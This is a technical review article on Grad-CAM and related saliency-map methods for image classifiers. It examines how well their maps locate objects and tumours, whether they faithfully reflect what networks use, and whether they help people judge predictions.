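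The median F1 score on PartImageNet, averaged over the parts, was 0.63 for a base-size vision transformer, 0.61 for the residual network ResNet-50, 0.50 for a tiny vision transformer and 0.39 for VGG-16. The fewer wrong labels a network gave, the higher its score. Tursun and colleagues infer that the maps of the best two networks cover more than half of the object. But an F1 score is not the share of the object covered, and with perfect precision, a score of 0.61 corresponds to a recall of only 0.44.

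Heads scored well in several of the results. For ResNet-50, reptile heads, biped heads and car bodies scored high, while bicycle seats and the tails of fish and bipeds scored low. VGG-16 did well on the heads of birds and snakes and badly on bicycle seats and aeroplane tails. The tiny transformer mostly missed the tails and feet of birds and reptiles and the mouths of bottles, and it also did poorly on snake heads.

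These lists come from summaries that GPT-4 wrote from the table of scores, and Tursun and colleagues themselves found its analysis shallow. The lists are better evidence for the general pattern than for the rank of any one part.

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. A boat's body is usually large, yet the tiny transformer's maps covered it very poorly and covered the sail better.

### Distinctive parts and thin parts

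Grad-CAM maps tend to highlight distinctive parts because training raises the score of the correct class relative to the others. A pattern that many classes share, such as plain fur, raises all their scores together and hardly changes the probabilities, so training does little to increase its weight. Softmax also turns a modest lead in score into near certainty, so a network that gets this lead from the head alone can ignore the tail with almost no increase in loss. Grad-CAM then gives high weights to the channels that respond to heads, and the tail stays dim in the map.

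Whether a feature is distinctive depends on the other classes. The Blue Grosbeak's map probably covers the blue body because that colour separates it from most other birds.

Some evidence suggests that hiding parts of the training images makes a network use more of the object. Tursun and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained with Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, and CutMix, which replaces part of each image with a piece of another. The maps from the Cutout and CutMix versions covered small parts better, such as bottle mouths, the tails of four-legged animals and car mirrors. But the overall median rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, so this training changed the maps much less than the choice of network did.

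Thin parts would be hard to mask accurately even if the network relied on them. Suppose a bird's leg is 4 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, the network has a 14 by 14 grid, and the map lights up exactly the column of cells that the leg runs through. After enlargement, a threshold of 50 percent puts the edges of the mask half a cell to each side of the column's centre line, so the mask is 16 pixels wide and the IoU is at most 4/16, or 0.25. On a 7 by 7 grid the mask is 32 pixels wide, and the limit is 0.125. A higher threshold narrows the mask around the column's centre line, but the leg may run a few pixels to one side of that line.

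The size of the grid cells is not always the main limit on the score. Chen and colleagues also tested a smaller CLIP model whose last layer has a 9 by 9 grid instead of 12 by 12, and gScoreCAM scored 16.22 percent on parts, almost the same as with the finer grid. If cell size were the main limit, the score should have dropped, although the two models also differ in other ways.

The best single feature map had an IoU of 0.76 with the target, and a random one had 0.145. The 12 by 12 grid could therefore outline many whole objects fairly well, and much of the error came from weighting the wrong channels. Choosing better channels would help less with a thin leg.

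### Medical images

Medical collections often include outlines that experts have drawn, so researchers can check the maps against the exact region that matters for a diagnosis. Many studies report the Dice overlap, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The two shifted blocks of 16 squares that share 9 have a Dice score of 18/32, or 0.56, and an IoU of 0.39. Dice is higher than IoU whenever the overlap is partial, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

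Nguezet, Fute and colleagues reported such overlaps for brain tumours in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (May 2026). Their collection has 4,834 magnetic resonance images, each with a true mask, covering three kinds of tumour. The best of their nine networks labelled 460 of 483 test images correctly. They computed three kinds of map from the same layer of this network, turned each map into a mask, removed pieces smaller than 50 pixels and closed small gaps.

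| Method | Mean Dice | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.384 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.157 |
| Score-CAM | 0.236 | 0.155 |

These scores are low even though Nguezet and colleagues chose the thresholds using the true masks, which would not be available in a hospital. For every test image and every method, they tried thresholds from the 70th to the 97th percentile and kept the one with the highest Dice score against the true mask. The chosen values ranged from the 71st to the 96th percentile. A threshold at the 71st percentile keeps the brightest 29 percent of the pixels and one at the 96th keeps 4 percent, so choosing the threshold from the true mask gives the method a rough measure of the tumour's size.

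Each network also had a second output, trained on the true masks to segment the tumour. Because the networks were trained with these masks, the study doesn't show what a classifier trained only on labels would achieve, although Nguezet and colleagues describe masks from saliency maps as needing no segmentation training data.

They attribute the remaining error mainly to the coarseness of the maps. Coarseness can't explain the gap between the three methods, since all of them used the same layer and grid. Replacing only Grad-CAM's channel weights with those of Grad-CAM++ raised Dice by 0.136. With either method, the mask matches the tumour poorly, so a language model that describes the tumour from the mask would be working from an inaccurate region.

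#### Larger networks

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, also from May 2026, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks, which often have richer features, produce better maps. They used 11 networks, five explanation methods and three image collections. Two collections contain chest X-rays, one with outlined COVID-19 infections and the other with outlined pneumothoraces, which are pockets of air that cause a lung to collapse. The third contains photographs of cats and dogs.

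Their main measure, relevance rank accuracy, needs no threshold. It is the share of the map's $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the true outline, where $K$ is the number of pixels the outline contains. A random ranking would score, on average, the fraction of the image inside the outline, which is 0.181 for COVID-19, 0.297 for the pets and 0.014 for pneumothorax. The table gives the scores for Grad-CAM.

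| Network | Parameters (millions) | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.258 | 0.368 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.219 | 0.360 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.229 | 0.373 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 23.5 | 0.266 | 0.458 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.253 | 0.411 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.221 | 0.383 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on chest X-rays | 6.9 | 0.349 | 0.357 | 0.020 |
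| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 85.5 | 0.195 | 0.313 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 302.8 | 0.203 | 0.315 | 0.016 |

Across all five methods and two measures, Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests of whether size mattered within a family of networks. They found no significant difference in 48. The largest network came first in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small. The evidence for Grad-CAM alone is mixed. The largest ResNet did best in its family on the pets, and the largest DenseNet did best in its family on COVID-19, but among ResNets without pretraining, the smallest narrowly led on COVID-19. The highest COVID-19 score of all, 0.349, came from a network whose training had not converged.

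The two vision transformers score close to chance on every collection, but this may have little to do with their size. Cedro and Chlebus took the maps from the last transformer block, where the patch vectors may no longer affect the model's output, so these results are weak evidence about large models.

Networks can classify images well even when their maps miss the outline. On the pneumothorax images, most networks ranked a diseased image above a healthy one more than 80 percent of the time, yet all the Grad-CAM scores were close to chance. The average outline covers 709 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 0.7 of a cell on a 7 by 7 grid, so a map that is one cell off misses it completely. Cedro and Chlebus also think the networks may have relied on something outside the outlines, which overlap scores alone can't confirm or rule out.

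#### Testing the layer against chance

In *Malaria I*, a study from July 2026, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues directly tested how much a coarse grid reduces the maps' accuracy. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a small classifier, to recognise the malaria parasite's life stages in images of single blood cells, each 64 pixels wide. They then made Grad-CAM++ maps and measured the share of each map's total brightness that fell inside the box around the cell. Because the images were cropped closely around the cells, a map with evenly spread brightness would score about 0.83, the box's share of the image.

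| Layer | Grid | Share of brightness in the box | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, the usual choice | 2 by 2 | 0.8343 | 0.8340 |
| An earlier layer | 4 by 4 | 0.8831 | 0.8346 |

The map from the last layer was no better than chance. On such small images it has only four values, too few to separate the cell from the narrow margin around it. Apurba and colleagues then computed maps from several earlier layers of the same trained network. The one in the table beat chance by 0.0485 on 326 correctly classified images, a difference far too consistent to be an accident. It beat chance for all four life stages, by margins ranging from 0.0334 for the pale ring stage to 0.0791 for the schizont, a late stage in which the parasite has visibly divided.

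A layer one block earlier in the network, with the same 4 by 4 grid, did not clearly beat chance. A finer grid therefore helped only when the features were deep enough to identify the parasite. Selvaraju and colleagues preferred the last layer on larger photographs because of the same trade-off.

The box fills so much of the image that even a perfect map could beat chance by only 0.165, and the better layer reached about 29 percent of that. The box also surrounds the whole blood cell, while the parasite may occupy only part of it. Apurba and colleagues suggest that microscopists could use the maps to check predictions for individual parasites, but the test shows only that the maps highlight the cell more than its margin. Checking whether they highlight the parasite would require outlines of the parasites.

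## Whether the map shows what the model used

Overlap scores don't measure whether an explanation is correct, as Draelos and Carin argue. If a network labels a photograph "train" because of the tracks, a correct map covers the tracks, and its IoU with the outline of the train is close to zero. A map that covered the train would score high but misrepresent what the network used. This matters most to people checking whether a classifier relies on shortcuts, such as distinguishing nurses from doctors by their hair.

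Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran into this problem with brain scans. Gliomas and meningiomas, two kinds of tumour, fill about the same number of cells in the last layer's grid, 2.5 and 3.0. In the median scan, the SVD-Fusion CAM map put 4.2 times as much brightness inside a meningioma as an even map would, but only 1.7 times as much inside a glioma. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the tissue around them, so the classifier may have recognised gliomas partly by changes outside the outline. In that case, the map would be correct despite its low score. But a poor map of a classifier that used only the tumour could get the same score.

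### What the averaged gradient hides

Arithmetic can settle part of the question. Suppose a single channel has two cells, both with the value 2, and the gradients of the class score are 3 and −1. In a network that multiplies each value by its own weight and adds the products, the score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, with the first cell adding 6 and the second subtracting 2.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a channel weight of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and multiplies both cells by it, which gives the map [2, 2]. The two cells look equally important, although setting the second to zero would raise the score from 4 to 6. The error is worse if the channel's values are 1 and 3. The score is then 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0 and the map is [1, 3], so the brightest cell is the one that lowers the class score.

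HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's own method, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

$$L_c(i,j) = \sum_k g^k_{ij}\,A^k_{ij}$$

For the two sets of values, this gives [6, −2] and [3, −3], the cells' true contributions. For display, the software sets negative values to zero, as it does for Grad-CAM.

Draelos and Carin prove that the contributions are exact if the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel, and the class score is

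$$S_c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij}\,A^k_{ij} + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^k_{ij}$, so the HiResCAM map contains the terms of this sum, added up over the channels. Its cells add up to the score minus $b$. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights of a channel by their average, and its cells no longer match what the network added.

The guarantee holds only for maps from the last convolutional layer, and only if a single fully connected layer follows. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, and Draelos and Carin guarantee neither method on such networks. On networks that end the way CAM requires, such as standard ResNets and DenseNets, the two methods give the same map, so the fault doesn't affect the usual Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet.

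### Which map people prefer

To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs, Draelos and Carin needed networks on which the two methods give different maps. They removed the averaging step from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, so that a fully connected layer followed the feature maps, and trained both networks on PASCAL VOC. They then measured how far each map was from the cells' true contributions. HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, because its map consists of those contributions. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

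They also showed online workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had made each map. Five workers looked at each pair and answered which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. This gave 3,750 answers from 42 people. Workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18. For dogs, workers favoured Grad-CAM on focus in 53 percent of answers and HiResCAM in 26 percent, and saw no difference in the rest.

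Grad-CAM also produced better masks than HiResCAM on the ResNet, although it describes the network less accurately. With the best threshold for each method and class, its mean IoU was 31.8 percent, compared with 29.1 percent for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging the gradients spreads the highlight beyond the places the network used, and in photographs of a single object the extra area often lies on that object.

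The spreading can hide the network's use of background. In one of their examples, the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" covers only the plant, while the HiResCAM map shows that other parts of the photograph also raised the score. The spreading can also suggest a mistake the network did not make. For two lung abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which have nothing to do with the diagnosis. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs when applied to the same network and scans.

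### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for the same fault in a network that cannot use part of the image. They took a version of VGG-16 with a final grid of 14 by 14 cells and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the rest of the network. The cells in the upper five rows respond to large, overlapping areas of the photograph, so the network still receives information from most of it. But the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent of the image, cannot affect the output. Trained on ImageNet, this network labelled 66.5 percent of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network with those weights intact.

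Grad-CAM cannot show the block because it gives each channel a single weight. Suppose a channel responds to animal heads, and its gradient is 1.4 in every cell of the upper five of 14 rows and zero below. The average is 1.4 × 5/14 = 0.5, and Grad-CAM applies it to the whole channel. A head at the bottom of the photograph, which the network does not use, therefore appears as bright as a head at the top.

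To see how often this happens, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind at the bottom. They made one set by joining pieces of two photographs and the other with an image generator. They then took the square root of the sum of squared map values in the unseen strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. An evenly bright map would score 49 percent.

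| Method | Joined photographs (%) | Generated pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM, which uses only the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Score-CAM uses no gradients and still highlights the unseen strip, so the cause is the single weight per channel and not the gradient.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the effect occurs in a simple network with random weights. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image contains anything, including the part that the network can't see. This happens because the weighted sum of the channels is as likely to be positive as negative when the weights are random, and the ReLU removes only the negative half. We can infer little about trained networks from the proof, so the evidence for them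 is the experiment.

HiResCAM scores zero, but its map is blank over the lower 61 percent of the image, although only 24 percent is invisible to the network. The pixels in between can affect the output through the upper cells, but HiResCAM places their contribution where those cells are. Its guarantee therefore applies to cells of the last feature maps, which may draw on pixels some distance away.

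### Replacing what the network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether a map depends on the trained network at all. A map that looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned can't explain what the network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports two tests. The first replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting at the output and moving towards the image, and compared the new maps with the original ones after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

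Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed both tests. Grad-CAM's maps changed as the weights became random, and they broke into disconnected pieces when the labels were shuffled. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

Grad-CAM passed overall, but on structural similarity, which compares two pictures patch by patch, its maps from the randomised Inception network stayed as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Smooth, enlarged maps may score as similar on this measure even if their bright regions move.

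*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues, however, that the outcome depends on the task. It describes tests on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. For example, one network learned to name the shape in an image and another to name the digit beside it. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these tasks, with maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. But in an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, any network's map may fall on that object. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

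Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues repeated the weight test on 60 brain scans with newer methods. They randomised only the final classifying layer, which leaves the feature maps intact but makes the network unable to classify. The rank correlation between the maps made before and after this change should be low. It is 1 if all places rank in the same order in both maps and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

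| Method | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

LayerCAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 30.7 percent of scans, compared with 19.9 percent for Grad-CAM. But LayerCAM's map barely depended on the classifier, so its brightest point probably fell on tumours because they stand out in the feature maps.

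A map can pass the test and still be wrong. Grad-CAM's map for the network with the blocked rows depends on the trained weights, but it highlights an animal that can't affect the network's output.

### Networks retrained to change their maps

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that someone who controls the network can largely choose what the map shows. In the paper's example, a company must prove to a regulator that its income predictions don't depend on race or sex. Instead of removing the bias, a developer could retrain the network so that the explanation no longer shows it.

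They started from trained ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and continued the training with an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second is small when the map looks the way the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In one version, the second term measures the distance between the map and a fixed pattern, such as a bright frame around the edge of the image. Another lowers the map's values where it was originally brightest. A third swaps the maps of two classes, so that in a picture containing both objects, the map for "African elephant" covers the fire engine and the map for "fire engine" covers the elephant.

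Heo and colleagues retrained networks to fool explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation tests. Retraining lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 percent and top-5 accuracy by about 1 percent. It altered the maps throughout ImageNet's validation photographs, not only on the training images. Retraining against one explanation method also altered the maps from others.

Retraining changes the network as well as the map, so a changed map may still show what the network uses. But if the network still recognises a streetcar in the middle of a photograph almost as well as before, it is unlikely to have started relying on the photograph's border.

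In a network that ends the way CAM requires, a map can highlight regions that don't affect the class probabilities. Suppose we add a channel that is bright along the border of every image and has the same positive weight for every class. This raises all the class scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, yet every map gets a bright border. Each map still correctly breaks down its class's score, but the border doesn't help explain why that class beat the others.

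*DiffGradCAM* (2025) proposes a remedy of this kind. It bases the map on the contrast between classes that softmax uses, so the frame in the example would cancel out. The paper also introduces harder test cases, in which the retrained networks keep their accuracy but move the bright region to places such as the image border. Their maps stay about as concentrated or spread out as those of comparable networks, so a check of how concentrated the brightness is would miss the manipulation.

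Manipulating a network's pixel gradients can damage its Grad-CAM maps even when Grad-CAM isn't the target. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), researchers trained networks so that the gradients at the pixels matched a meaningless patch in the top left corner. Accuracy did not suffer, but the Grad-CAM maps became unreadable too. The researchers' own explanation method stayed fairly stable in the same test.

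### Hiding parts of the image

Changing the photograph and measuring how the class score changes is a test that needs no special network or proof. In their original evaluation, Grad-CAM's developers masked patches of 2,510 PASCAL VOC photographs one at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and each saliency map.

| Method | Rank correlation with the occlusion map |
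|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

The Grad-CAM paper concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. Grad-CAM did score higher than they did, but its rank correlation of 0.254 with the masking maps is weak. Squared, it means that the order of places in one map accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Some disagreement is expected, because a gradient describes a tiny change and masking a patch is a large one. Guided Grad-CAM scored highest but failed the randomisation tests, so the two kinds of test don't favour the same methods.

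Two newer tests, deletion and insertion, rank pixels by their brightness in the map. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph in that order, brightest first, and runs the network after each step. If the map is right, the network's score should fall early. For example, if the pixels are removed in four equal steps, the score might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 with one map, and from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with another. The result is the area under the curve of score against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. It is 0.21 for the first map and 0.51 for the second. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a higher area is better.

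Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran both on 180 VOC photographs. The IoU figures come from the full set of 1,401.

| Method | IoU with the object's box | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.43 | 0.372 | 0.821 |
| LayerCAM | 0.40 | 0.371 | 0.813 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.361 | 0.837 |
| HiResCAM | 0.35 | 0.341 | 0.854 |

The four methods rank in the opposite order on deletion from their order on IoU. The gaps are small, but the reversal is consistent with Draelos and Carin's finding that spreading the highlight improves the mask and weakens the explanation.

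Average drop, the measure on which Fusion-CAM did well, is the fall in the network's confidence when it sees only the highlighted parts of a photograph. Researchers usually multiply the photograph by the map, so a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves both the photograph and the confidence unchanged. That map gets a perfect score without singling anything out, so the measure favors methods with broad highlights.

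All these tests also share the problem that a photograph with holes in it looks unlike the training images. When the score falls, the network may have lost evidence, or the edges of the holes may have confused it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues met this problem when they tested their own method on brain scans. The version that adds a finer layer located tumours better than the single-layer version but did worse on deletion (0.510 against 0.453, where lower is better). They explain that a detailed map removes scattered pixels, which damages the picture less than one solid hole does. This explanation favours their method, but it is plausible, and if it is right, deletion partly measures the shape of the highlighted area.

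### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 methods under identical conditions on ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer transformers or hybrids. Every method explained the predicted class for the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, for which object outlines exist. Two methods work only on ViT-B/16, so only 11 can be compared on all eight networks.

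Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness with two scores that compare the values in a map with the changes in the model's output when parts of the image are altered. The more common one, faithfulness correlation, did not separate the methods. All its averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the scores of single images varied by more than 0.2 around them. A statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). To limit computation, they altered only 224 values of the image at a time and repeated this 20 times. Such small changes may hardly affect the output, so other settings could give clearer results.

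The other score, the faithfulness estimate, blocks out 448 values at each step and separates the methods somewhat better. The differences between them were not quite significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.055).

The two localisation measures were the pointing game, with a box around each object, and the share of the map's brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. The boxes are large, so a random point lands inside one about 60 percent of the time. An even map would have 18 percent of its brightness inside the outline. The table shows Grad-CAM's results, with its rank among the 11 methods in brackets.

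| Network | Pointing game | Brightness inside the outline | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 (joint 1st) | 0.58 | 0.229 (1st) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 (1st) | 0.56 | 0.013 (6th) |
| Swin-B | 1.00 (joint 1st) | 0.51 | 0.052 (5th) |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 (5th) | 0.43 | −0.005 (6th) |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 (1st) | 0.60 | −0.093 (8th) |
| MobileViT | 1.00 (joint 1st) | 0.55 | −0.005 (9th) |
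| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 (10th) | 0.39 | 0.149 (3rd) |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 (11th) | 0.27 | 0.114 (3rd) |

Grad-CAM ranked first on both localization and faithfulness only on ResNet-50. On MaxViT-S and MobileViT, it never missed the object's bounding box, but it ranked eighth and ninth on faithfulness, and 40 to 45 percent of the map's brightness fell outside the object.

Averaged over the eight networks, the methods' rankings on the pointing game and the faithfulness estimate have little in common. Grad-CAM ranks similarly on both, second on the pointing game and third on faithfulness. But SmoothGrad, which averages the pixel gradients of several noisy copies of the photograph, ranks first on the pointing game and ninth on faithfulness, while the plain pixel gradient ranks tenth and first. Because the faithfulness differences are barely distinguishable from chance, this is better evidence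 that pointing scores can't stand in for faithfulness than that the plain gradient is the most faithful method.

The results also depend on the network. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each network, compared the rankings for every pair of networks, and found an average rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A method that does well on a ResNet may therefore do badly on a newer model.

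The two EfficientViT networks use a form of attention that needs less computation and lets every position draw on the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues treat Grad-CAM's results on these networks as a failure because the brightest point often misses the object. Yet these are the only transformers on which Grad-CAM ranks near the top for faithfulness. The networks may store their evidence in cells away from the object, in which case the map would identify the right cells but mislead readers about where in the photograph the evidence came from. The faithfulness score is too noisy to confirm this.

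## What people learn from looking at the maps

Tests that use object outlines, random weights or masked pixels don't involve anyone looking at the map. A map can do well on all of them and still mislead a reader, so some researchers have run experiments with people.

### Naming the class and choosing the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two such studies with online workers. The first used PASCAL VOC photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object. They paired photographs with one of their two classes, which gave 90 pairs, and made a picture for each pair with each of four methods, 360 in all. The 43 workers answered which of the two classes a picture showed, and each picture received nine answers.

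The workers named the right class in 61.23 percent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a detailed picture of pixel gradients, and in 44.44 percent with Guided Backpropagation, the detailed picture alone. Guessing between two classes would be right half the time, so the detailed picture alone did not help them identify the class, and Guided Grad-CAM beat guessing by only 11 points. The study did not include the plain Grad-CAM map, which most software displays. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses a similar design for image-text models, in which 200 participants from 21 countries looked at maps without knowing which text prompt had produced them.

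The second study tested whether the pictures help people choose between networks. VGG-16 is more accurate than AlexNet on PASCAL VOC, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks labelled correctly, so that differences in the labels could not influence the workers' judgments. They showed 54 workers one picture from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 averaged 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

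The workers favoured the better network with or without Grad-CAM, which added 0.27 points. Guided Backpropagation produced most of the effect, even though its pictures hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights, so the workers may have been judging partly how clean the pictures looked. They also saw only correct predictions, so the result gives little evidence about whether the pictures help people spot mistakes.

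### Doctors and nurses

The best-known example of Grad-CAM maps exposing a flaw in a network comes from the same paper. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant photographs of each from a search engine. The network did well on other photographs from the search engine but reached only 82 percent accuracy on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

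The researchers then found that men made up 78 percent of the doctors in the search results and women made up 93 percent of the nurses. They added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same and trained again. The new network reached 90 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set. Its maps highlighted the white coat and stethoscope for a doctor, and the short sleeves for a nurse.

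The map suggested where to look for the flaw, but it could not show that sex was the problem, because a face also shows age, glasses and expression. The counts of men and women in the search results showed that, and they also explain why the first check missed the flaw. A classifier that looked only at sex would be right for 78 percent of the doctors and 93 percent of the nurses in those results, or 85.5 percent on average. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, it would score 50 percent. The network's 82 percent suggests that it also used other evidence.

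The retraining is the best evidence that the imbalance caused errors, although more varied photographs might have helped for other reasons. Sorting the errors by sex would have suggested the same problem without any map. But both networks labelled one photograph of a nurse correctly, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them, and the maps showed that one had used the face and the other the sleeves.

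This was a case study by researchers who knew the method well, and a gender stereotype is easy to recognise once a map highlights faces. The study does not show how often other people would notice such a flaw.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three other methods. Most participants had little experience of machine learning. The researchers used photographs of 200 bird species and left out the species names to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. They also ran some of the studies on ImageNet.

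In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own map, and chose the correct one and the one they thought the model had predicted. Guessing in this second task would be right 25 percent of the time. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM in percent.

| Task | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
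|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the single prediction | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Chose the correct class from four | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Chose the model's class from four | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

The maps gave participants some idea of what the model had chosen but almost none of whether it was right. Participants believed two thirds of the wrong bird predictions, a share almost as high as for the right ones. When the model was wrong, they identified its choice more than half the time but found the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing.

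*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE gets unreliable answers because it asks people to grade vague qualities on fine scales. The criticism is about methods that explain a prediction by matching the image to pieces of training images. It applies less to the task of choosing among four options, which has one right answer.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average across all the studies was 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Participants were willing to give up accuracy for explanations that did little to help them catch errors.

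Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave people more information in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the network's label and confidence, a definition of the label and three sample images, then decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, others a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, and others the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label. The label was wrong for two thirds of the images available for the test, and half of these errors occurred because the researchers had altered the photograph slightly to fool the network.

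| Shown besides the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet (%) | Correct decisions, dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on either dataset. Heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, the classifier with a confidence cut-off was right 80.79 percent of the time, compared with 84.79 percent for people who saw the confidence score and up to 88.77 percent for people who also saw a heatmap. But the heatmap made without using the classifier also helped, so the gain probably did not come from learning how the network made its decision.

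On ordinary photographs of dogs, people with a heatmap did worse than the classifier alone. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heatmap often covers a broad region of the dog's body without picking out the feature that identifies the breed. The Blue Grosbeak's map has the same weakness, since it covers the blue body, which the Grandala also has.

Maps that outlined the object well were not much more useful to people. Across the photographs, a Grad-CAM map's IoU correlated only weakly with people's accuracy on ImageNet (0.22) and negligibly on the dogs. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relation between how well a map located the bird and how much participants trusted the prediction.

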